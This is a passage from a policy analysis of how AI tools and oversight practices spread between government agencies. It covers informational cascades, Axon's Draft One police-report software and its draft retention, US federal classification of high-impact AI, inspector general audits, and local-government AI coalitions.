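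Human authors have one advantage: a judge, auditor or legislator can ask them what they meant. An attorney who chose a word can usually explain why, but one who accepted it from a chatbot may have to invent a reason. However, people forget and leave their jobs, and a chatbot can keep an exact record of every instruction and draft. If the agency keeps that record and lets outsiders read it, they could reconstruct how an AI-assisted rule was written better than they could for almost any rule written by hand.

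## When an early adopter's unvetted practice becomes the default

An agency may never decide whether to keep the instructions and drafts behind an AI-assisted document. It may just use the software's default setting or copy earlier agencies. An unvetted practice can become normal this way, even if every agency is trying to choose well.

### How careful agencies can all be wrong

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains why sensible people follow a crowd that knows very little. In an informational cascade, a person does best to ignore their own information and copy those who went before. For agencies, this falls between learning and emulation, because an agency cares whether a tool works but can see only that others bought it, not how it performed.

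Suppose agencies decide one after another whether to buy a tool that is not worth having. At first, they think it is as likely to be good as bad. Each forms its own judgement, perhaps from a demonstration, and is right 70 percent of the time. Each also sees what every earlier agency chose, but not why.

The first agency follows its own judgement, so the second can infer that judgement from what the first did. If the second agrees, it makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two judgements cancel out and it chooses at random.

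| First agency's judgement | Second agency's judgement | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 49% | Both decline, and a correct cascade starts |
| Right | Wrong | 21% | Half the time both decline, otherwise no cascade |
| Wrong | Right | 21% | Half the time both buy, otherwise no cascade |
| Wrong | Wrong | 9% | Both buy, and a wrong cascade starts |

If each judgement has probability p of being right, then after two agencies the chance of a correct cascade is p(1 + p)/2, of a wrong one (1 − p)(2 − p)/2, and of none p(1 − p). When p is 0.7, these chances are 59.5, 19.5 and 21 percent.

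The first two agencies both buy a good tool 59.5 percent of the time and a bad one 19.5 percent of the time, so a third agency that sees both purchases puts the chance that the tool is good at 75 percent. If its own judgement is unfavourable, that chance falls to 57 percent, which is still better than even, so it buys anyway. The fourth agency learns nothing about the tool from this purchase, because the third would have bought whatever its own judgement. Every later agency is in the same position as the third, so fifty purchases are no better evidence than two.

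If the first two agencies choose differently, the next two start over. The wrong cascade therefore eventually forms in about 25 percent of cases (19.5 of every 79). The chance that no cascade has begun after ten agencies is about 0.04 percent.

Copying is reasonable for each agency, since one that relied only on its own judgement would be wrong 30 percent of the time. But the group does worse than it could, because agencies that copy don't reveal their own judgements. If 101 agencies shared their judgements and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 0.01 percent of the time. More accurate judgements reduce the long-run chance of a wrong cascade, in which agencies keep copying a bad choice, but don't eliminate it. The chance is 37 percent when each agency is right 60 percent of the time and still 6 percent when each is right 90 percent of the time.

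A slightly better-informed first adopter can make the outcome worse. If the first agency is right 71 percent of the time and the others 70 percent, the second defers to it, everyone else follows, and all of them are wrong 29 percent of the time. If the first is right only 69 percent of the time, the second trusts its own judgement, later agencies have more information, and the long-run error falls to about 20 percent. Small agencies that assume a large one knows a little more may give up the independent judgements that would have corrected its mistakes.

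### What breaks a cascade

Cascades are fragile because they rest on few judgements. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that one public finding, even one slightly less reliable than a single agency's judgement, can make the next agency consult its own judgement again, no matter how many have already bought. They also calculated that when each judgement is right 75 percent of the time, the thousandth decision-maker has an 81 percent chance of being in the correct cascade without public findings, 86 percent with an average of one finding, and 98 percent with an average of ten.

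A cascade can also break when a late adopter has much better information, and so has reason to trust its own judgment over the crowd's, or when adopters suspect that conditions have changed. In one of the economists' examples, the right choice changes only 5 percent of the time, but the crowd reverses itself more than 9 percent of the time. AI products change every few months, so agencies always have a reason to reconsider, though reconsidering could end a good practice as easily as a bad one.

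In a New Mexico village in the 1940s, the share of corn growers planting a new hybrid rose from zero to 60 percent in two years because the hybrid yielded three times as much. Two years later the share was 3 percent, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse. Any household could discover the mistake by eating the corn. Tonsil removal lasted much longer, with surgeons operating on millions of children more or less routinely for decades without controlled studies to support it. In 1938 some English regions had half the national rate and others had three times the national rate, and local medical opinion was the only explanation anyone could find. Presumably a doctor could not tell from his own patients how they would have done without the operation.

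In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of later theory, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) report that cascade models still predict inaccurate and fragile decisions. A bad practice that spread only through a cascade should therefore be easy to dislodge, and one that survives bad publicity probably persists for another reason. The models also assume that every agency makes a choice, but product settings, official classifications and copied text can spread a practice to agencies that never considered it.

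### Police reports without drafts

Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to US police, sells an AI tool called Draft One that writes police reports. The Electronic Frontier Foundation investigated it in 2025 using police records and Axon's manuals. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a version of ChatGPT turns the transcript into a narrative. It does not use the video, and it leaves bracketed prompts where the officer should add information. The officer edits the text, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and pastes it into the department's records. At the time of the investigation, Draft One did not keep the original draft after the officer closed the window.

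Axon designed Draft One not to keep its drafts. Its product manager for generative AI told a roundtable that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* reports the company's defence that Draft One mirrors the way police already write reports, since departments have long saved only the final version. That is a fair description of typed reports, but an officer using Draft One is editing the software's account of the incident rather than his own. If a suspect says "yeah" to show he is listening and the final report records it as agreement, nobody can tell without the draft whether the software or the officer turned it into an admission.

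The remaining logs showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the draft contained. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they could not list their Draft One reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months because it required each report to include an otherwise optional line naming the tool, which staff could search for.

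The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) warned that a language model's inventions could compound errors in the transcript, and doubted that officers would catch them all. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refused to accept any police narrative written with AI. The district attorney in Santa Clara County, California, suggested that police disclose the tool in each report, but police in the city of Campbell started using it before Axon had finished the disclosure feature.

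Utah was the first state to legislate on police reports written partly or wholly by generative AI. According to EFF, its law, SB 180, requires these reports to carry a disclaimer and the officer to certify that he or she checked them. California's SB 524 went further. Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* reports that the governor signed it on 10 October 2025. In a California State Senate press release, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association argued for it because "police narratives become the default truth".

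| | Utah | California | Draft One's own settings, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI helped write the report | Yes | Yes, naming the program | Optional |
| Officer vouches for accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes, in wording the department can change |
| Department keeps the first AI draft | No | Yes, for as long as the report | Only if the department turns this on |

The text of *California SB 524* in AGORA also requires departments to record who used the AI and which footage it drew on. The AI's draft does not count as the officer's statement, so a defence lawyer can't treat an uncorrected machine error as something the officer said.

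Axon had to change its product or leave its Californian customers breaking the law. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a feature, announced for December 2025, that keeps the original draft, and attributes it to new legislation. Any US police department can use the feature, but it is off by default. Axon's reason is that departments should update their policies before they start storing drafts, which is sensible, since they need rules on how long to keep them. California therefore gave police across the country the option to keep original drafts without changing the default.

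Even a saved draft now reveals less than the legislators may have expected. Before Draft One writes the narrative, an officer can type or dictate extra details for it to include. Axon logs that the officer did this but does not store the words, so a false detail in the draft could have come from the software or the officer.

Some of Axon's defaults are stricter. Officers can't use Draft One for felonies or for incidents that ended in an arrest unless their department changes the settings. Departments can also require officers to change a minimum of 10 to 40 percent of the words, although moving words around counts. Another optional setting inserts absurd sentences into the draft, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels. Officers must remove these before they can submit the report. This catches officers who don't read the draft at all, but it is poor practice for noticing plausible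 errors, such as a misinterpreted "yeah."

### When AI counts as the basis for a decision

A tool's classification can also be a default, because it determines whether anyone has to test the tool. Under President Biden, US agencies had to apply safeguards to AI that served to "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. The Trump administration narrowed this to AI that is "the principal basis" for those outcomes. Suppose a model ranks 500 tips about possible threats and an analyst reads the top 50. The ranking significantly influences what happens to the other 450, but an agency could say the analyst's judgement was the principal basis for each investigation it opened.

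Brookings tried to measure the effect by matching more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies had flagged 207 of these as risky in 2024. They kept a high-impact label on 175 of them, or 85 percent, and downgraded the other 32. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. The downgraded uses included tools that help FBI field offices sort threats by urgency. Agencies also upgraded eight uses, including some in health care billing and diagnosis.

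Agencies still flagged 445 uses under the new definition in 2025, up from 351, but the flagged share of all reported uses fell from 16.5 to 12.3 percent. NASA accounts for more than a third of that fall. It reported 425 uses, up from 18, mainly because it began listing research projects, and only one of them is now high-impact. Matching also can't show how agencies would have classified their new tools under the old wording, and a narrower definition would matter most for new tools.

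Another 110 uses belong to types that the rules presume to be high-impact, but agencies decided they were not. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, calls the definition of high-impact "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, says it can be hard to tell whether a tool is the principal basis for a decision, but much easier to tell whether it is part of the process. Some agencies removed the high-impact label around April 2026, when they had to make uses with that label meet the safeguards or stop them. Removing the label saves an agency a good deal of work, though in some cases it may never have applied.

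On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, applied similar reasoning to hiring. Federal employment decisions are among the AI uses presumed to be high-impact. But according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM told department heads that using AI to write job announcements, evaluate applicants, check files before an offer and analyse hiring data is usually not high-impact. OPM argues that if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the AI's work, that review supplies the justification for the decision.

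OPM's test is reasonable when the independent review actually happens. Suppose 500 people apply for a job, the software scores and summarises them all, and an official carefully reads the 20 best files. The official has independently reviewed those 20 people, but the score decided the outcome for the other 480, so on a strict reading of the test the tool is still high-impact. An agency that adopts OPM's general conclusion but skips the exception no longer has to test the tool, assess its impact or monitor it, which are the steps most likely to reveal that nobody read the 480 files.

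Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clear instructions but called applicant evaluations the memo's "most striking example" of a tool that could strongly affect a decision and escape the safeguards. He noted that several agencies had already used the same reasoning in their inventories. Within months, an interpretation that individual agencies had reached on their own became government-wide advice. They may all have drawn it from the same phrase in OMB's rules rather than from one another. Either way, the next agency to buy a hiring tool will start by assuming that the safeguards probably don't apply. OPM says it wanted to help "overly cautious" agencies that had been assuming they did.

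### Copied text

Practices spread between governments through copied text because copying a paragraph is easier than writing one. Nou and Nyarko found that the rules US agencies copy from one another can be two decades old. Old text can be well tested, but agencies that copy it also take on any outdated assumptions.

Copied text is harder to correct than shared software because an agency that notices a flaw corrects only its own copy, while a supplier's correction reaches every agency that uses the software. If 21 agencies copy a flawed paragraph and each has a 10 percent chance of noticing the flaw, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one will notice, but on average 19 of the 21 will keep the flaw.

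Courts can start the copying between agencies. In November 2026 an Arizona judge released a man accused of drunk driving, finding no probable cause for the arrest because the officer's report disclosed that AI had helped write it. ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026) reports that the judge did not rule out the case returning. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Judge Tosses DUI Case After Trooper's AI-Written Report* (2026) identifies the tool as Truleo, not Draft One.

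*MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that within two weeks, local prosecutors had emailed police agencies about how to disclose AI use. The prosecutors also circulated proposed wording. *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (The Phoenix Focal, 2026) says this followed two cases in which a court commissioner had found too little information about what the AI had done. Police departments in the county have a strong reason to copy the wording, since these prosecutors decide whether to take their cases. If it satisfies judges, it could become standard long before anyone checks whether it tells a defendant anything useful.

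Legislators can also copy one part of a law and omit another that it depends on. California's required notice states that AI wrote a report "either fully or in part" but doesn't identify which part. The law also requires agencies to keep the first draft, which shows what the AI wrote. A state that copied only the notice requirement would label its reports accurately but have no way to find out what the software had contributed. Utah's earlier law already has this weakness.

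### Why an unvetted practice lasts

The ways a cascade breaks suggest when a bad practice will survive. It lasts if its errors stay hidden, because no unfavourable finding reaches other agencies. It also lasts if the people it harms don't know that a tool was involved, or if nobody has to answer their complaints. Visible errors aren't enough on their own to end a practice, since the Robodebt scheme ran for years while recipients disputed their debts.

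An agency may accept public evidence that a tool makes mistakes and still keep it because staff have forgotten the old routine. A shared supplier can hold a setting in place across hundreds of departments, as Axon did with the missing drafts, or change it for all of them in one update. The last condition is the lack of a review date. Without one, someone has to decide to reopen the question, which usually means admitting that something may have gone wrong.

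As a rough calculation, suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that evidence of harm becomes public, and a 20 percent chance that an agency that sees it drops the practice. Each agency then has a 2 percent chance of dropping the practice each year, so about 90 percent would still follow it after five years.

| Change | Agencies still following the practice after five years |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
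| A review in the third year that is certain to find the harm | 74% |
| Easier switching, so that half the agencies act on evidence | 77% |
| Both | 41% |

The inputs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them much. A review and easy switching each do little without the other, because agencies must both know there is a reason to switch and find it easy enough to do.

### A department that stopped

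The police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, was the first agency to test Draft One, and it dropped the tool in 2024. Anchorage, Alaska, dropped it the same year because it saved no time. Techdirt, drawing on a Forbes investigation published in July 2026, reports that Manchester also saw no time savings. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, compared how long officers with and without access to Draft One took between starting and filing their reports. Those with access were no faster, because they spent time removing irrelevant details, correcting mistakes and adding what the software had missed.

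Most of Manchester's officers nevertheless believed that Draft One had sped them up. The people best placed to notice the problem therefore missed it, and it came to light only because the records system had logged the times and a researcher examined them. This refines the condition about hidden errors. An agency can correct a mistake that isn't obvious, but only if there is a record from which somebody can work it out.

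The other conditions were mostly absent. The burden fell on officers, who could have complained to their own managers, although most were content. Switching back was easy because officers without access were still typing their reports, and Draft One is an add-on that a department can drop without replacing its other systems. The supplier was shared, but that did not stop the department from leaving. The test also served as a review, since Manchester was still deciding whether the tool was worth having. The case fits the list reasonably well, but a single reversal can't show which condition mattered most. To find out, researchers would need to compare it with similar departments that kept the tool.

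The reversals in Manchester and Anchorage did not spread. At the end of 2025, EFF described the technology as proliferating, and *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) found a small but growing number of departments adopting it. If police forces had been following one another on thin evidence alone, bad news from the first adopter should have made at least some of them hesitate.

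Other departments may be adopting Draft One despite Manchester's result because the product has improved. Axon now prompts officers for missing details before the software writes the draft, which might save some of the editing that slowed Manchester down. Some departments may never have heard about the result. Axon also already supplies cameras to many of them, which makes Draft One easy to add. Officers like it too. A sergeant in Heber City, Utah, says that AI report writing saves him six to eight hours a week, even though the software once wrote that an officer had turned into a frog because it had picked up a Disney film playing in the background. His estimate may be right, but it needs checking against time stamps because many Manchester officers misjudged their own speed.

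Manchester measured time, which departments hope to save by buying the tool. Police have less reason to count the errors left in final reports, because those errors mostly harm other people, such as defendants. To find out how often its officers let a mistake through, a department would have to compare the final reports with the original drafts, which it won't have unless it has turned on Axon's retention setting.

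## Whether oversight spreads as fast as the tools

Oversight practices, such as a police department keeping its AI drafts, spread between governments as AI tools do. A higher authority can order them, officials can copy them from other agencies, or a legislature can write them into law. Governments have tried all three since at least 2024, which is long enough to see how many agencies each method has reached and whether those agencies now do anything differently.

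### Safeguards by order

In March 2024 OMB gave federal agencies until 1 December to apply its safeguards to AI that affected people's rights or safety, or to stop using it. By mid-December agencies had reported 227 such uses. OMB had granted extensions of up to a year for 206 of them (91 percent), according to *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, a government web page. The extensions postponed the safeguards but did not waive them. Before granting an extension, OMB looked at why the agency was late, how it would limit the risks in the meantime and which services might stop if the AI went offline.

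The figures for single safeguards look much better. Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, reported in January 2025 that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent, though fewer than half of the uses affecting rights had a way to appeal or opt out. Both sets of figures can be right, because a use misses the deadline if it lacks even one safeguard. If each of ten safeguards were in place for 80 percent of uses, independently of the others, about 11 percent of uses would have all ten.

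OMB then replaced the memo in April 2025, before most of the extensions could run out, and set a new deadline of 3 April 2026, 16 months after the original. The number of AI uses agencies reported rose by 69 percent between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required information about safeguards. A blank field can mean that nobody ran the test or that nobody filled in the form, so this is better evidence of how little outsiders can check than of how little agencies had done. According to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) left questions about harmful effects, disparities between groups and appeals unanswered in 90 percent of cases in 2024.

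For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done by 3 April.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, and had paused or ended any use that fell short |
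| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but listed the independent review as unfinished |
| State | Retired one use, and gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact, and had not finished the safeguards for its one deployed use |
| Energy | Reclassified two Copilot products as not high-impact |
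| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had posted no update |

Veterans Affairs (VA) had far more to do than most agencies and still met the deadline, so an order can work, at least on paper. But an agency could also meet the deadline by switching a tool off or by deciding that it had never been high-impact, which takes the least work. That decision was probably correct for Energy's Copilot licences, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision.

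Agencies hardly used waivers. The one that FedScoop found in use covers a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which the Energy Department doesn't class as high-impact. The low number of waivers doesn't show that agencies were meeting the safeguards, because an agency can avoid them more easily by changing a system's high-impact label in a spreadsheet than by issuing a waiver, which requires a formal finding about that system and a report to OMB.

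DHS, which has more than 50 high-impact uses, posted its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had filled in most of the missing safeguards. However, Customs and Border Protection downgraded a tool for checking travellers' identity without giving a reason, and erased the safeguard information it had published. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader in use since September 2025 back to pilot status, where the full safeguards don't apply, and deleted its safeguard information too. ICE also revealed that it had been using a translation tool for immigration interviews since June 2025, a year before the public could read about it.

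Other changes were improvements. DHS reclassified one airport screening tool as high-impact. ICE retired the Hurricane Score, a model it had used since 2019 to rate how likely migrants awaiting a decision were to abscond. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the model hadn't helped as ICE intended. If so, having to document the tool may have prompted someone to ask whether it was worth keeping. But in October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford judged in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards.

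### What happens when someone checks

Agencies compile their own AI inventories. In 2026 several offices of inspector general (OIGs), which audit federal departments from within, compared those inventories with what the agencies were doing.

USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) reviews how the Department of Agriculture (USDA) handled seven of OMB's requirements. The department had appointed a chief AI officer and published a compliance plan, a strategy and an inventory. It had not updated its policies to cover AI, written a policy on generative AI or applied the safeguards to high-impact uses. It had met the requirements for an appointment or a public document and missed those that would change how staff work. Of the 82 AI uses in operation, 73 had started without an authority to operate, the security approval that every system needs. The auditors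 also checked eight uses that looked high-impact and found no documented review of whether they were. They blamed a process that prioritized adopting AI over governing it.

The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) covers two general chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which the department offers to staff for work that may involve patient information. Of the 135 prompts staff had shared in an internal library, 79 were clinical, mostly for drafting notes or summarising a patient's care. The VA had classed a dedicated note-writing tool, Ambient AI Scribe, as high-impact, which meant testing it before use. It had not classed the chatbots that way, although staff were using them for similar work. The department's leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and put the responsibility on each user. But unlike a search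 engine, which shows a doctor existing pages, a chatbot writes a new summary of the patient, which may contain a drug the patient never took.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) told OMB it had no high-impact AI uses. Its inspector general then found a pilot, missing from the inventory, that looked for fraud in pandemic loans. SBA managers said the pilot wasn't high-impact even though it would flag loans as potentially fraudulent, but the inspector general disagreed. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) also reports that the agency had not yet convened its AI governance board.

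Other checks found tools missing from the lists. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found that the tax service had left out several contracted AI tools that help build criminal cases. Records that campaigners obtained in court give a rare measure of how complete ICE's inventory is. The agency was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, and Lawfare reports that 23 of them, or 55 percent, appeared in the public inventory.

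Auditors tend to look where they expect trouble, and the USDA inspection used the 2024 inventory, so these agencies may be worse than average. They agreed to nearly everything the auditors recommended, but most agencies haven't been audited. Health and Human Services (HHS) labels two uses high-impact, a fraction of 1 percent of its inventory, compared with 59 percent at the VA, according to FedScoop's calculations. Some of the gap exists because the VA runs hospitals and HHS mostly doesn't. HHS OIG's *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), announced in July, may explain the rest.

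Auditors also need records of how officials used AI. In August 2026, the National Archives advised agencies on which AI material they must keep (Graham 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). Text that a chatbot produces becomes a federal record if, for example, officials rely on it in a decision or circulate it to others. Even then, it may count as an "intermediary" record under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, and an agency can destroy such records once the next version exists. This is consistent with how agencies treat an employee's rough draft, but it lets an agency lawfully delete the only text that could show an auditor what the software wrote and what the official changed. The guidance doesn't cover what agencies must keep for lawsuits.

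### Copied templates

The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly local governments, spreads oversight practices but cannot require agencies to adopt them. It began when the city of San José asked AI suppliers about privacy and data use, got reluctant answers and learned that other cities had the same problem. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, about 50 agencies attended the first meeting in November 2023. In March 2024 the coalition published its first templates, including an AI policy and a FactSheet, a standard form for suppliers to describe their products.

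The GovAI Coalition had over 850 member agencies by August 2025, 17 times as many as 21 months earlier (GovAI Coalition, 2025). The number of AI uses reported by US federal agencies grew about fivefold between 2023 and 2025. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that written rules can spread as fast as tools when someone else has already written them. The coalition's coverage is still thin. The United States has about 90,000 local governments, most of them tiny, so even if every member were a local government, the coalition would reach about 1 percent of them.

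Members join for a mix of reasons. A town that copies San José's policy because San José is in Silicon Valley is emulating, while one that studies another city's FactSheet before buying the same product is learning. The coalition encourages learning by asking members to share their policies, contracts and examples of use.

It is much harder to tell whether joining changes what an agency does. The coalition counts policies members have based on its templates, more than 100 cooperative contracts and more than 50 examples of use. It doesn't report how many members turned down a tool, changed a contract or found an error because of a template. Its starter guide advises an agency to name one existing employee as its "AI Expert", who needn't be an expert yet, and allows one person to fill several roles. That is realistic for a small town, but the same person may then buy, promote and check a tool.

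The guide also suggests that agencies choose which AI uses to prohibit by thinking of ones that conflict with their values and confirming that no department currently does them. A ban written this way changes nothing when it takes effect, although it could stop a later purchase. One way to test the coalition's influence would be to ask members for the incidents they have logged under its incident response template. If hundreds of agencies have adopted the plan and almost none has recorded incidents, most of them probably aren't looking for them.

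The FactSheet is more likely to have an effect because the supplier fills it in, and a company can ignore one city's questions more easily than the same questions from several hundred customers. It also saves both sides effort, since the next city can read the existing answers. By August 2025, members had posted more than 50 FactSheets.

In 2026 San José's council voted to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit. Macasero, in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role*, reports that a $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation will pay for the change, that gaining nonprofit status should take about nine months, and that at least 900 agencies now belong, including some in Canada, Britain and Spain. Independence makes sense because San José, which has a $56 million budget deficit, could have cut the staff who run the coalition. But the nonprofit plans to raise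 some of its money from private sponsors. Cities founded the coalition to get straight answers from AI suppliers, and it would depend on those suppliers for some of its income if they became sponsors.

### Registers and laws

Canada's federal government acted earlier than most. Since April 2020 its directive on automated decision-making has required departments to assess a system's impact before launching it and to publish the result. The directive sets four levels of impact, with stricter safeguards at each higher level, and a person must make the final decision at the top two. It is a policy rather than a statute and covers only federal departments.

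British departments have been slow to publish transparency records like the one DWP published for its fraud model. The Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 in January 2025, the year after the government told departments to publish them. The Dutch government did not at first require agencies to list their algorithms in its register. Both countries rely on agencies to submit their own entries, and nobody seems to have checked either set of entries against an independent list, as campaigners did with ICE's.

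The European Union's AI Act sets the most extensive written requirements. Public bodies that use high-risk systems, such as systems that evaluate eligibility for benefits, must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, assign trained staff to supervise the system and register its use in an EU database. Police, migration and border agencies register in a section that the public can't see. The Act originally required compliance from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties to as late as December 2027. Each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

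The Act's 2024 text also gives public bodies until August 2030 to bring older high-risk systems into line, unless the design changes significantly before then. An agency that adopted early could run an unassessed system for years, while a later adopter has to assess the same system before using it. New laws often give existing systems extra time, which is understandable because switching them all off at once would stop payments. But this means the tools other agencies are most likely to have copied are the last to face review.

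### Why oversight lags

Of the four causes of diffusion, coercion has done the most to spread oversight, while the other three have spread oversight less than they spread tools. Competition mostly discourages oversight, because a city that tests a tool for three months loses the publicity to one that doesn't. Emulation spreads policies more readily than monthly checks of a sample of letters, because other agencies can see the policies but not the checks.

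Agencies can learn from each other's AI purchases only if someone records what happened. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that GAO examined AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA, and that none of the four was systematically collecting lessons from those purchases. GSA is meant to buy for other agencies, so its lessons would be especially useful to them.

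The people inconvenienced by a safeguard are also rarely the ones who benefit from it. If a test delays a tool by three months, the agency's staff notice the wait. If the test finds a fault, it may protect a few hundred claimants who never learn of it. The official who insisted on the test is therefore more likely to hear complaints from colleagues than thanks from claimants.

Oversight also needs people with particular skills. Brookings counted 318 federal job advertisements in 2024 asking for AI skills, but only 160 for full-time AI specialists from the start of 2025 to its April 2026 report. The staff cuts of early 2025 fell heavily on employees still on probation, who included many of the specialists the government had just recruited.

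In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, a USDA security official, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" and said he wanted AI to do the work and then report back to staff. Will reports that Rojas would allow this only where an agency had analysed its networks and had a very good framework for managing risk, and that he cited USDA's network defences as an example. Those defences may well be sound, but USDA's inspector general had reported five months earlier that the department had not adequately assessed the risks of all its AI uses, so it did not yet meet his test. Rojas also said that the country needed AI regulation, and mentioned railways and nuclear power as precedents.

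Officials from other agencies at the same event disagreed with him or stressed other points. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection wanted humans kept in the loop, and said that whoever gives a gun to a child remains responsible for the consequences. Joe Croghan of the National Institutes of Health said his institute was building rules on data and spending into its AI platform now, because doing it later would be "like herding cats". The National Nuclear Security Administration allows only specific models and monitors them continuously. The last two approaches partly address the same shortage, since built-in rules and a short list of models both leave staff with less to review.

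An agency can also keep requiring human review while giving employees less time to do it. Suppose ten employees, each working seven hours a day, check 420 AI-drafted letters a day, which gives them 10 minutes per letter. If cuts leave seven employees and the tool doubles the number of letters, they have 3.5 minutes per letter. A person must still approve every letter, but no document records that the review has become cursory.

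For drafting tools, fewer but more careful checks may work better. If staff spend 10 minutes on each of 300 randomly chosen letters, 50 hours of work in total, and find no errors, they can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. Sampling works less well for decision tools. A 1 percent error rate across 100,000 benefit claims would affect 1,000 people, and a sample would miss most of them, so each would still need a way to have a person review their case.

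### The case against heavy review

Officials who resist review often have a good reason, since useful tools help nobody while they wait. The VA's high-impact uses include AI that helps doctors read colonoscopies and breast scans, and delaying them could mean missed cancers. Brookings lists a risk-averse culture among the main obstacles to AI in government and warns that a pilot started today may be obsolete before it reaches most staff. VA leaders told auditors that they had put quick access to chatbots ahead of "safeguards deemed impractical", according to FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* (2026). They had some support from OMB, which told agencies in a 2025 memo to cut unnecessary bureaucracy as well as apply the safeguards.

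Whether a review before launch is worth the delay depends on how long a fault would otherwise last. Assuming that the review always catches a harmful tool, it pays when

q × h × T > (1 − q) × b × d

where q is the chance that the tool is harmful, h is the harm it would do each month, T is the number of months before anyone would notice and stop it, b is the monthly benefit of a good tool and d is the length of the review in months. Suppose a good tool prevents 8 serious errors a month, a harmful one causes 8, the chance of harm is 10 percent and the review takes three months. The delay then costs 21.6 errors on average. If agencies spot a harmful tool within six months, skipping the review costs only 4.8, so the critics of review are right. If it takes five years, skipping the review costs 48. The two sides break even at 27 months. Michigan's automatic fraud findings lasted almost two years,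 and Australia's Robodebt scheme about four.

Detecting problems quickly after launch can replace some of the review before launch, which suits products that change every few months. But agencies have to monitor their tools to do this, and many haven't started. DHS began using its airport screening tool in June 2026 and recorded the required appeal process as not applicable, even though a mistake could stop someone from travelling.

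Reviewing one tool heavily can also push people towards another that nobody has reviewed. The VA was still piloting Ambient AI Scribe, with testing and safeguards, when all staff already had Copilot Chat. A busy doctor without access to the pilot would naturally use the chatbot. The VA would probably have protected patients better by checking both tools moderately than by checking one thoroughly.

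After the inspector general's warning in January 2026, the VA began working with the Defense Health Agency to let staff report AI-related problems through a patient safety system they already used. This doesn't delay any tools and needs few extra staff. But when the auditors finished their review, the VA had no way to mark which notes AI had helped write. A nurse who finds a wrong dose in a patient's record can report it, but may have no reason to suspect that it came from a chatbot.

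## Forecasting the spread, tool by tool

A researcher needs to know which agencies use each AI tool, and when they started, to forecast how far the tools will spread between agencies and how much of that spread will come before anyone reviews it. No government seems to publish this information. The nearest substitute is the US use case inventory. Journalists and researchers often quote its yearly totals as a measure of adoption.

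### What the federal totals count

Federal agencies listed about 710 AI uses in 2023, 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. Government Executive put the last increase at 105 percent and Brookings put it at 69 percent because they used different totals for 2024. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies on 17 December 2024, the day after the deadline. The updated page, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), listed 2,133 uses from 41 agencies by 23 January. The additional 376 uses all came from the Justice, Transportation and Education departments and the National Credit Union Administration, which reported late. The 105 percent figure therefore counts late reports as growth. Justice's uses also account for the entire rise, from 227 to 351, in uses flagged as affecting rights or safety over those five weeks.

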